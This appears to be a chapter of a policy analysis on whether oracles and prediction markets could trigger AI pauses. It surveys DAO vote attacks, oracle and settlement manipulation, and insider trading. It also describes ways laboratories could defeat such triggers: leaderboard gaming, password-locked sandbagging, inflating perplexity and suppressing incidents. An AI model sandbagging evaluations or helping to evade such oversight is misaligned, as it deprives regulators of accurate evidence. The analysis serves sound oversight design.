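In November 2023, members of Indexed Finance, a smaller project, narrowly voted down an attacker who had bought tokens, voted with them and sold them again within about ten hours. A second attacker then bought enough tokens to win a vote. But the members had already started a vote to lock the treasury permanently, and it would finish first. That threat allowed them to bargain, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape partly to luck.

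Attackers have continued to succeed with late votes. In October 2026 an attacker took control of Hifi Finance in a last-minute vote, created 25 million tokens and moved about $1 million of users' collateral, according to a blockchain researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). In 2024 Feichtinger and colleagues had listed Hifi among six DAOs in which at least one holder had more tokens than the total number of assigned votes.

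### Paying for votes without buying tokens

A briber can leave the tokens with their owners and pay only for the votes. Paladin Lending lets holders deposit tokens in a pool and earn fees from people who borrow the voting rights. The borrower never holds the tokens, so needs no collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues found that these pools held too few tokens for an attack to succeed with those votes alone.

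Delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, may be cheaper to bribe than owners because they lose nothing when the token's price falls. But most delegates are publicly known, so they risk their reputation and perhaps prosecution. Researchers have built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would buy votes secretly so that other voters could not react. The survey reported none known to be in use.

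In the best-known bribery scheme, the briber pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, describes it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. His example is a vote on whether a statement is true, in which everyone who sides with the majority receives a reward *P* and everyone else receives nothing.

Suppose the true answer is "no". The briber makes a binding promise to everyone who votes "yes": if "yes" loses, they will each get *P* plus a small extra amount, ε (epsilon). If "yes" wins, the briber owes nothing. One voter's payoffs are then:

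| The voter's choice | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---:|---:|
| "No" | *P* | 0 |
| "Yes", without the promise | 0 | *P* |
| "Yes", with the promise | *P* + ε | *P* |

Without the promise, a voter does best by voting with the others, but the promise makes "yes" better in both columns. A voter who is sure the bribery will fail has as much reason to vote "yes" as one who is sure it will work. If all the voters reason this way, "yes" wins, the oracle pays them the ordinary reward, and the briber keeps the money.

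In this attack, the briber pays obedient voters only if the attack fails. The $1 bribes in Deb and colleagues' example work the same way. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* analyses two other kinds of bribe, one paid for obeying instructions and the other paid only if the attack succeeds.

Voters have to believe that a briber will pay them. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and release it automatically, provided it can check how people voted. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study the effects of cheap bribery contracts that require no trust between the parties, although they focus on the voting that keeps a blockchain running. UMA's voters submit sealed answers but reveal them in the second stage, so a program could still check them.

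### Replies to the bribery argument

The table treats each voter as too small to affect the result. A commenter on *The P epsilon attack precommitment in cryptoeconomics*, an online forum post, objects that this leaves out the case in which the other voters are evenly split. The last voter then decides the majority and earns *P* either way, so the bribe gives no advantage and even the slightest preference for the truth should decide their vote. Few people would expect to be in that position unless they held a large share of the votes.

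Penalties raise the amount a briber must promise. If an outvoted voter loses *s* as well as missing the reward *P*, the promise must exceed *P* + *s*. Buterin discusses a design by Paul Sztorc in which the penalty grows as the vote gets closer, and the losing side forfeits its whole deposit when the split is almost even. With $20 million deposited, a briber would need to be able to pay a little over $10 million if the attack narrowly failed, which would deter a small gambler but not a large AI company.

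Voters could also try to cheat the briber. If 51% voted "no" and 49% voted "yes", the true answer would win and the briber would have to pay the 49%. But every "no" voter would earn more by switching sides, so Buterin expects the agreement to split the vote to collapse. Another proposed defense lets each vote decide who gets the rewards from the previous one, so that an attacker has to corrupt every later vote too. Buterin finds this fragile, because an attacker who paid everybody in one distant round would give voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate.

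*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that even the plain vote may be somewhat resistant to bribery, because an opponent can make the opposite promise and compensate "no" voters if "yes" wins. Each voter then does best by ending up in the minority, so "yes" is no longer always the better choice, and one of the two sponsors must pay. In a dispute over an AI pause, however, somebody would have to be willing to match a laboratory's promise. A rival might do so when the truth suited it, but members of the public who would benefit from a true ruling would find it hard to raise the money together.

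In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin explains why voting alone cannot guard against bribery. Suppose 80% of voters answer "yes" and 20% answer "no". The 80% may be honest and the few dissenters bribed, or the 20% may be honest and everybody else bribed. The votes are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the votes can tell them apart. Buterin's answer is to split the system when voters disagree, as Augur does.

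Buterin's system would freeze voters' deposits for an hour after each vote. During that hour, anyone could challenge the result by putting up 50 times the ordinary reward. A challenge would split the system into two versions with separate tokens. In the version that accepted the challenge, people who had voted for the rejected answer would lose ten times the reward. If users then moved to the truthful version, nobody would gain by voting falsely.

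Users must then work out which version is true. Buterin proposes that machines and other systems that cannot judge this should follow whichever version's token has the higher market price, and admits that a manipulator could fool them for a while. A manipulator could also temporarily fool a legal trigger that followed the price automatically, but would eventually lose money on the false version's tokens.

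How much of this would happen in practice is uncertain. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions is vulnerable to the same bribe but has survived, perhaps because enough participants behave honestly that attackers doubt they would succeed. In most recorded takeovers, the attackers bought or borrowed tokens, so they did not need to predict how other voters would respond.

### What carries over to an oracle for AI

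Borrowed votes would remain a danger to an AI oracle even if its rules prevented flash loans, because a few days' interest is trivial compared with the value of avoiding a pause. Late deposits would also remain a danger, since UMA accepts them. Moonwell's voters could watch the tally and rally against the attacker, but UMA keeps answers sealed, so honest voters learn how a vote is going only when it is too late to change it. They might notice a sudden large deposit, but not which answer it supported.

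The risk from low turnout applies less directly to oracles. Half an ether would not be enough to capture UMA, which penalises missed votes and requires a minimum number of tokens behind any answer. Such a minimum protects an oracle only while its tokens are expensive. Neutron's attacker needed many tokens, but they had become cheap as the project declined. An AI trigger might remain law for ten years, and in that time traders could lose interest in the oracle's token and its price could fall.

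Voters may also have less reason to resist an attack on an oracle than one on a DAO's treasury. The value of a DAO's tokens depends partly on its treasury, so token holders who defend it are protecting their own holdings. A false ruling by an oracle may endanger the public, but the oracle's token holders lose very little by letting it pass unless it hurts the token's price.

A waiting period helps the defenders of a treasury because the funds stay in place, but a laboratory that can keep training benefits from the delay. To get the benefit that Cosmos Hub's operators got by halting their network, a regulator would have to stop the training run while the dispute was open. A competitor could then temporarily stop a rival's training by starting a false dispute.

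The comparison most favours an AI oracle on anonymity. BonkDAO's attacker could hide behind a few wallets, but everyone would know which laboratory had gained from a ruling that its model was safe. That laboratory would have offices, employees and licences to lose, and investigators could demand its records. But its gain would not prove that it had bought the votes. An investor, a supplier or a foreign government might buy them without telling the laboratory, and would be as hard to trace as BonkDAO's attacker.

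An attacker who drains a treasury is also repaid at once, and can use the proceeds to fund bribes or, as at Beanstalk, to repay a loan. Someone who buys a ruling on AI has to find the money elsewhere and wait for the outside stake to pay off. That would exclude attackers like Term's, who started with almost nothing, but not a company with billions in cash. A thief has no reason to spend more than the treasury holds, which for BonkDAO was $21.2 million. The lowest of the earlier estimates of what a laboratory might gain by avoiding a three-month pause is $170 million, eight times as much. There would also be no stolen tokens for an exchange to freeze.

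## Whether the facts behind the ruling can be altered

A laboratory would not need to buy votes if it could change the evidence that honest voters see.

### Mango Markets: an accurate report of a distorted price

Mango Markets was a crypto trading platform that let customers borrow against the value of their accounts. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used this feature to withdraw about $116 million, more than the $104 million all its users held there. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023), a civil suit by the American securities regulator, describes how he did it.

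Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. One account then sold the other a bet on the price of 488 million MNGO, Mango's governance token, at 3.82 cents each. Any loss in one account would be a gain in the other, so Eisenberg could make money from the two bets only if he collected the gain and abandoned the loss.

Mango's oracle calculated the token's price from three outside exchanges. Over about 20 minutes, Eisenberg bought more than 4.5 million MNGO, mostly on those exchanges. Few people traded the token, so his purchases pushed its price as high as 91 cents on some exchanges, and the price of the bet on Mango reached 54 cents. The winning account showed a paper gain of about $245 million. Eisenberg borrowed $116 million against that gain in 19 transactions. The SEC alleges that he never meant to repay it. The token soon fell below its original price.

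Even at the 91-cent peak, 4.5 million MNGO tokens would have cost only about $4.1 million, and most of the purchases were made at much lower prices. The SEC lists orders on one exchange that bought more than a million tokens for about $75,000. The oracle had correctly reported what people were paying. Using prices from three exchanges gave little protection, because one buyer could afford to move the price on all of them.

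The attack also gave Eisenberg votes on what Mango should do about it. According to McMillan's *DeFi Platform Mango Loses $117 Million in Smart Contract Exploit* (2022), he proposed to return $46 million and keep $70 million if Mango did not seek criminal charges or freeze his assets. He cast over 33 million votes for the proposal using tokens he had acquired in the attack, but it needed about 100 million and failed.

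Mango's leaders then offered to let Eisenberg keep $47 million on similar terms. He voted for that proposal too, and it passed with about 97% of the votes. Two leaders who had helped negotiate it cast 53% of all the votes, according to the SEC, so it would have had a majority without his tokens. Customers who had lost money had little influence over a settlement that gave up their claims.

The vote did not bind prosecutors. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the trial judge overturned all three verdicts in May 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so they could refile them.

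The judge acquitted Eisenberg after finding that he had not misrepresented anything to Mango, because the platform had no terms of service and valued his collateral automatically. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and maintain enough collateral (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

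The decision did not make it lawful to distort an oracle's sources. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed. The CFTC (2023), the American derivatives regulator, had also filed a civil suit, its first over oracle manipulation on a decentralised exchange. Still, the designers of an AI trigger should write down what companies are forbidden to do to the evidence, because a court might not infer it from the software. They should also expect a slow remedy, since the judge's ruling came more than two and a half years after the money had gone.

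### Five-minute bets on bitcoin

MNGO's price was easy to move because hardly anyone traded the token. Bitcoin is among the most heavily traded crypto assets, but even its price can be vulnerable if a contract depends on its value at a single moment.

Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price at the end is at least as high as at the start. Until August 2026, each price was a single reading from Chainlink, an oracle service that combines data from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compared the contract's trading records with bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, between July 2025 and 8 April 2026. The contract launched on 12 February, so the paper could look for changes in trading on Binance after that date.

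The study found a burst of one-sided buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period. The net flow of orders in one direction was about 50% higher than before the launch. In the 6% of periods where the bet was still close to even, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Within the next ten seconds, about a quarter of the price movement reversed in the close periods, and about a tenth in the others. If real news had moved the price, it should have stayed at its new level.

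In a typical period, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar Polymarket contracts and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Someone trying to change the result could trade less bitcoin than that, because they only had to move the price for a few seconds. Bitcoin's median movement over five minutes was 0.066%, so a small push could be enough.

Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual final bursts of trading, about 1,600 periods, as manipulated. When a burst went against a side that traders had given a 90% to 100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Honest trading can also make a favourite lose, so this comparison does not establish intent. Dai and colleagues also considered whether the bursts came from dealers trading bitcoin to offset the risk of their Polymarket bets, but dealers have little risk left to offset when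 a bet is almost decided, and they would normally trade gradually rather than in the last ten seconds.

The study identifies 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect periods, or about $5,000 per period, and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues chose the wallets by their profits, so the group's gains are unsurprising. A later change in Polymarket's rules provides better evidence.

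On 7 August, Polymarket began using average prices, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push could then move the settlement price only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets had made $7.4 million in suspect periods. Over an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Some decline was likely in any group chosen for past success, but the bursts also stopped moving bitcoin's price and changing the results.

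The other remedy in the study is a longer contract. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but one-sided trading at its close rose by only about 7% and the price did not reverse. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which a share π of traders know bitcoin's true value and the rest buy or sell at random. In the model, one final order can change the result only if earlier buying and selling have almost balanced.

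After two earlier orders, the chance of this is (1 − π²)/2, where π is the share of traders who are informed. If that share is 30%, the chance is 45.5%. By the same reasoning, it falls to about 15% after ten orders and less than 0.1% after 100, because informed traders keep moving the price towards the truth. A bigger push could still succeed, but it would cost more.

Using several sources protects a ruling on an AI contract only if the sources are independent. Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but traders who profit from price differences kept those prices close together, so pushing the price on Binance also moved the combined figure. Similarly, five newspapers repeating one company's press release would give an oracle no more protection than the press release itself.

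Averaging over time also works less well for AI capabilities than for asset prices. Suppose a rule is triggered when the average of the last six monthly test scores reaches 50%, and a new model raises the score from 20% to 80%. The average reaches 50% only after the third high score, two months after the test that first revealed the danger. Repeating the test several times in one week would guard against a lucky or doctored result without adding much delay.

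### A sensor, a map and a reporter

People may also have interfered with facts outside financial markets. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, asked police to investigate suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Polymarket used the sensor's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and sudden rises on two days had made unlikely bets pay off. Because one instrument determined the result, a person with a heat source could change it without the large sum of money needed to swing a token vote.

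Other rulings depend on a source that an organisation's staff maintain, such as a war map. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found an unauthorised change to its map of Ukraine. The change showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, and a Polymarket contract about a location there depended on the map. The institute removed the change, but the contract had already been settled as though Russia had taken the location. The institute did not say that a bet was the motive. Anyone with permission to edit the map could have changed the ruling without knowing how the oracle worked.

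In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground in Israel. People who had bet on whether Iran had struck the country that day urged him to write that the explosion had come from an intercepted missile. Some threatened to kill him. He left the report unchanged and published an account of the threats.

A contract on AI could put similar pressure on a reporter. Kalshi's contract on whether a laboratory will pause names *The New York Times* as a source, so the outcome could depend on whether an article says a pause was "for safety reasons". The laboratory would hardly need to threaten the reporter, because it could offer an interview and a different explanation, which is legal and common practice for companies.

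### The facts an AI contract would use

Most of the possible evidence about AI comes from the companies that the ruling would affect, or depends on their cooperation.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who could alter, delay or withhold it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard | The site's operator, from users' votes | The operator, organised voters, or a laboratory choosing which models to submit | Hundreds of votes, or lost publicity |
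| Benchmark score | Whoever runs the test, often the laboratory | The laboratory or the test's designers | Staff time and some computing |
| Outside evaluation | An evaluator with access to the model | The evaluator, or a laboratory that limits access or redacts the report | Criticism, unless the law requires access |
| Incident report | The laboratory, a victim or a journalist | Mostly the laboratory, when the incident happens internally | A fine or lost licence if somebody finds out |
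| Company disclosure | The laboratory | The laboratory | Almost nothing for a delay, but possible legal liability for a false statement |

#### Leaderboards

Arena, the site used to settle Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI, shows users two anonymous answers to the same request and calculates ratings from their votes on which is better. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that a contract on the best model gives little information about technical progress. One company can stay first while every model improves, or lose first place without any model becoming more dangerous.

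*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Publishing only the best result would raise the published score even if all 27 were equally good, because each rating includes some luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the luckiest of 27 will on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

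Attackers may also be able to rig the votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attacks and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Arena calculates all the ratings together, so an attacker could help a model even by voting in contests between two others. The simulated attacks did not have to get past the live site's defences, which may make a real attack more expensive. But a company that can hire people to write training data could also afford to hire people to vote.

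Both methods were meant to raise a score, which companies usually want on a leaderboard. Under a capability threshold, a laboratory would want a low score, and it could leave its strongest model off the site and lose only some publicity. A rival who wanted a pause would have to get that model onto the site before votes could help.

#### Benchmarks and perplexity

A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, also depends on how much help the model gets. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version released the following April and got about 10%. The two tests used different amounts of computing and somewhat different sets of problems, so both results could have been reported honestly. If a contract had said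 only "scores 20% on FrontierMath", the oracle would have had to choose between them.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a task each time, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory that wants to stay below a 50% threshold can allow one attempt and report the result truthfully, even though someone trying to misuse the model would keep trying.

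A laboratory could also deceive testers deliberately. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly on chosen subjects unless the request contained a password. An outside tester without the password would see only the weak performance. The training is cheap for a laboratory, but the people who carried it out might tell a regulator.

Laboratories would run into some of the same problems if they limited capability by perplexity, as has been suggested. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If the geometric mean of those probabilities is one in eight, the perplexity is 8.

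In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make the model better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Anthropic has an interest in the choice of measure because it would be subject to any such limit, but it published its own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

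A laboratory could game a perplexity score by making its model look worse than it is. If it mixed the model's predictions equally with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the probability assigned to most correct words would fall by almost half, and a perplexity of 8 would rise to nearly 16. The laboratory could restore the original model whenever it liked by removing the random guesses. An inspector with access to the model could detect this, but an oracle that received only the final score could not.

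#### Outside evaluations

An independent evaluator takes some of these choices away from the laboratory, but still needs the laboratory's permission to see private models and records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

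Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means people outside the two organisations have to accept METR's judgement of the evidence. A public oracle could confirm that METR had published a conclusion, but could not check whether the conclusion was right.

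A redaction also gives some traders an advantage, because Anthropic's employees and METR's evaluators know what the missing pages contain and everybody else can only guess. Publishing the evidence would make trading fairer, but it might speed up the research that the trigger was supposed to control. A regulator could read the evidence in private, but the market price would then be less useful, because the regulator would know more than most traders.

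A laboratory can affect the next report without corrupting an evaluator. If access is voluntary, it can offer fewer records or a shorter visit and cite security as the reason. Evaluators who expect to need access again may soften their wording. A legal right to inspect models would reduce this pressure, but the laboratory would still know better than the evaluators which records to ask for.

#### Incidents and company disclosures

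A contract could depend on an incident, such as a model escaping from a test environment. Outsiders may learn of an attack on a hospital or a bank without the laboratory's help. But if the incident stays on the laboratory's computers, employees there decide whether to call it an escape, a software fault or a planned experiment.

Mandatory reports help only if the penalty is large enough to deter companies from hiding incidents. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and set a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation. That is less than 1% of the lowest estimate above of what Anthropic might gain by avoiding a three-month pause. A company would also risk its reputation and perhaps other charges, but only if someone discovered the omission. The law also exempted the reports from public records requests, so traders could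 not have used them to settle a market.

Voluntary disclosures are weaker still, because a company controls both their wording and their date. Polymarket's ruling on Strategy's bitcoin sale showed how much the date can matter. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The two organisations could disagree honestly about such an estimate, but an oracle that relied on the August report would have accepted Anthropic's estimate without examining the disagreement.

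### Staff who know the answer, or control it

Laboratory employees may know the outcome of an AI contract before anyone else, and some may be able to change it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) makes the same distinction for officials, who may foresee a decision or have the power to make it. It rates the risk of insider trading highest for decisions by institutions such as armies and central banks, whose advisers and staff often learn of them before the public. A laboratory's decision to release or pause a model is a decision of this kind.

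The study covers 435,672 Polymarket markets that closed between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It looks at "longshot" bets, in which a wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less. These bets picked the winning outcome 14% of the time across all markets, 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. In the last 12 hours before military markets closed, more longshot bets were on the winning side than on the losing one.

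These figures justify an investigation, but the collective warns that they do not prove insider trading. Public expectations may have been wrong. Bets on the same event also win or lose together, so a few surprising military strikes could account for much of the 52%. Even so, the difference between military markets and the rest is large, and it appears in markets where a small group could have known the answer in advance.

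Precise contracts make private knowledge more valuable. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks in Yemen, a "yes" share cost an average of 43 cents when the contract covered more than a week, but 10 cents when it covered a single day. A successful $1,000 bet would earn a profit of about $1,325 at the first price and $9,000 at the second. An AI regulator would want exact dates and thresholds so that the oracle had less to interpret, but this would also let insiders profit more.

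In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Some political bettors have also been able to influence the result. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that Kalshi banned and fined several candidates who had bet on themselves. Campaign staff also told NPR that they had made thousands of dollars by betting on the basis of private polling.

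Exchanges can detect some of this trading. By October 2026 Polymarket had an investigations team of 16, and an unnamed person familiar with the cases told NPR that the company had referred at least two election cases to the CFTC. Kalshi used campaign finance records to block campaign staff from betting on elections, but one staffer got around it. No public register lists everyone who knows an AI laboratory's test results, so the laboratory would have to supply the names and keep adding contractors. A blocked employee could still ask a friend to trade. Customers of Polymarket's international platform can trade with cryptocurrency without giving their names, though Polymarket's head of investigations told NPR that her team had always managed to identify potential suspects.

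The law may also fail to cover some trades on inside information. In July 2025 an American appeals court vacated the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the digital art marketplace OpenSea, whom prosecutors had accused of trading on confidential information. The jury instructions had wrongly allowed a conviction even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea (Mayer Brown, 2025). A secret test result for a new model would probably have commercial value to the company developing it. It is less clear that the company could sell or otherwise profit from the knowledge that its safety team was about to recommend a pause, which might be the most useful information a trader could have. Other laws, or a contract's own rules, could still prohibit the trade.

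A complete ban would keep what laboratory staff know out of the forecast. But the market cannot easily pay them for information without also paying them to change the result. Suppose a "no" share costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the model stays below its threshold. An employee who knows that it will stay below can make 60 cents on each share. If the employee holds the same share and can turn a true "yes" into a "no", doing so is worth a full dollar, because the share would otherwise be worthless.

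For a share that costs *c* dollars, information is worth 1 − *c* dollars and changing the result is worth $1, so the incentive to change the result is always greater. Limiting each employee to 1,000 shares would cap the gain from changing the result at $1,000, but it would also cap the reward for information at $600 in this example. Few engineers would risk their jobs to reveal or conceal the truth for $600.

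The conflict would be smaller if the people allowed to trade knew the result but could not affect it. An accountant who sees an unusually large computing bill might qualify. But the people who know most about a dangerous capability are usually those who designed or ran the test, and they could lower the score by leaving out a tool. Many of them also own shares in the laboratory, so they would have a stake in a favourable result even if they were banned from trading in the prediction market.

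## Whether a trader can move the price that sets off the decision

A laboratory facing a price trigger would only have to trade until the price reached the safe side, and could leave the oracle and the evidence alone. The cost depends on how much money it takes to move the price and how quickly other traders push it back.

### What it costs to move a forecast

A contract on an obscure AI test might attract few traders, so a sponsor could fund an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) analyses the best-known design. If the program has sold *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, it charges each new buyer the resulting increase in

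*C* = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)).

The price of the next "yes" share is exp(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets. The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter. Doubling *b* doubles both the cost of any given price movement and the most the sponsor can lose, which is *b* ln 2 if the market opens at 50%. By the formula, buying "no" shares until the "yes" price falls from *p* to *r* costs *b* ln(*p*/*r*).

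Suppose *b* is $1 million and a contract asks whether a laboratory's existing model will reach a stated score on a test that evaluators will run in six months. The price is 30%, and a regulator will stop further training if the price is above 20% at the end of the month. To push it down to 15%, the laboratory buys about 887,000 "no" shares at an average of 78 cents, spending *b* ln 2, or about $693,000. If 30% is the right forecast, those shares are worth 70 cents each, so the laboratory's expected loss is about $72,000, provided no one pushes the price back up.

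The next table gives the cost of smaller and larger pushes from the same starting price.

| New price | Laboratory's outlay | Expected loss if 30% is right | Outlay needed to restore 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | $182,000 | $6,000 | $69,000 |
| 20% | $405,000 | $28,000 | $134,000 |
| 15% | $693,000 | $72,000 | $194,000 |
| 10% | $1,099,000 | $154,000 | $251,000 |

Moving the price just below the trigger would therefore cost the laboratory about $28,000 on average. The lowest earlier estimate of what Anthropic might gain by avoiding a three-month pause was $170 million, about 6,000 times as much.

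A deeper market would be an expensive defence. To make the push to 15% carry an expected loss of $170 million, a sponsor would have to set *b* at about $2.4 billion, and could lose up to $1.6 billion if the market opened at 50%. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats *b* as the price a sponsor pays for information and proposes setting it by the importance of the question. It adds that a sponsor might reduce *b* once key information becomes public. That would save money in an ordinary market, but if the price triggers a decision, it would also make the price cheaper to move shortly before that decision.

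### The argument that manipulators improve prices

The calculation leaves out other traders, who can profit by correcting the price. Someone who knows that 30% is right and sees a price of 15% can buy "yes" shares until the price recovers. The trader needs $194,000 to do this, much less than the laboratory needed to push the price down, and expects a profit of $72,000, which equals the laboratory's expected loss. If traders restored the price after every push, the laboratory would have to push it down about 2,360 times before its expected losses reached $170 million, and would tie up $1.6 billion in bets.

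Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt a standard model of trading in which informed traders hide among "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. They add a manipulator who has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the target and the actual price. The other traders do not know the target.

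In this model, the manipulator's average target does not affect prices. If traders expect a laboratory to push a forecast down by about ten points, they allow for those ten points when they trade. Only the unexpected part of the push can distort the price, and the push is as likely to be smaller than expected as larger. Greater uncertainty about the target can even raise average accuracy, because it increases the profits available to informed traders and so gives them more reason to study the question. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* similarly argues that manipulators are in effect noise traders whose losses attract informed traders.

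The post also distinguishes the effect of a particular trade from the effect of having manipulators in the market. If everyone else's trades stay the same, a manipulator who buys more does raise the price. The theory relies on other traders changing their behaviour because they know that manipulators exist. This argument is strong where informed traders have plenty of money and many chances to trade, but weaker for an AI trigger, which acts on the price at a single moment. A market can be accurate on average and still be wrong on the day a regulator consults it. The best-informed people may also be laboratory employees whom the market's rules bar from trading.

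Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had privately informed traders exchange simple assets while outsiders forecast the assets' values from the prices alone. The prices reflected only part of what the traders knew, but they improved the outsiders' forecasts. When the experimenters gave some traders a stake in what the outsiders forecast, those traders tried to distort the prices. In his post, Hanson counts laboratory and field studies as confirmation that manipulators do not reduce accuracy.

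Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, point to a later experiment in which manipulators succeeded in misleading the people watching the market. Those manipulators had ample funds and a single aim, which makes them more like a laboratory facing a pause than an ordinary gambler.

Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse a manipulator who does not care about trading losses. In their model, the manipulator's best strategy is to trade like someone who has received very strong evidence for the favoured outcome, which makes it hard for other traders to tell whether the evidence is real. They propose limiting how far the price can move at once. This would restrain a laboratory that made one large trade, but a laboratory that started early could still move the price in small steps, and the limit would also slow down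 anyone trying to correct it.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long a false price lasts outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a site whose users trade a platform currency that they could convert into donations to charity. From December 2023 to April 2024 they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points in one group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five points in another, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

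The bets opened a gap of ten points between the first two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---:|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Because the researchers chose the direction of each bet at random, differences between the questions cannot easily explain the effect. They also left out closely related markets, and dropping more of these did not change the result.

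After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. They had moved 47% of the way back in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave traders a second forecast to compare with the price. The figure for other markets was 23%, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Markets were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparisons do not prove that adding traders or a second forecast would make a given market safer.

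Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders dislike risk and have limited money, so each stops betting once the bet suits their own beliefs and wealth. In their basic simulation, 11 traders hold a wide range of beliefs, and the price recovers by only about 40% after a push. It recovers even less if traders also treat the price as evidence, because the false price then changes their beliefs. Hanson and Oprea's result depends on informed traders responding strongly to a chance to profit, but the traders in this model respond too weakly to remove the whole error.

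The markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Few people will work hard to correct a $2 bet, so a follow-up used 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved prices by four points, spending an average of $15.72 per market, and prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on every day measured. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Manifold closed most of the markets before the researchers had a full week of data for all of them.

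Neither experiment shows what would happen in a market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a five-point push might last longer there, because undoing it would cost more and traders might take an expensive bet as a sign of real knowledge. They also suspect that a very large push would look implausible and fade sooner. A laboratory could avoid that problem by moving the price gradually. If a contract were already trading near its trigger, a lasting change of two or three points could be enough to set off the decision.

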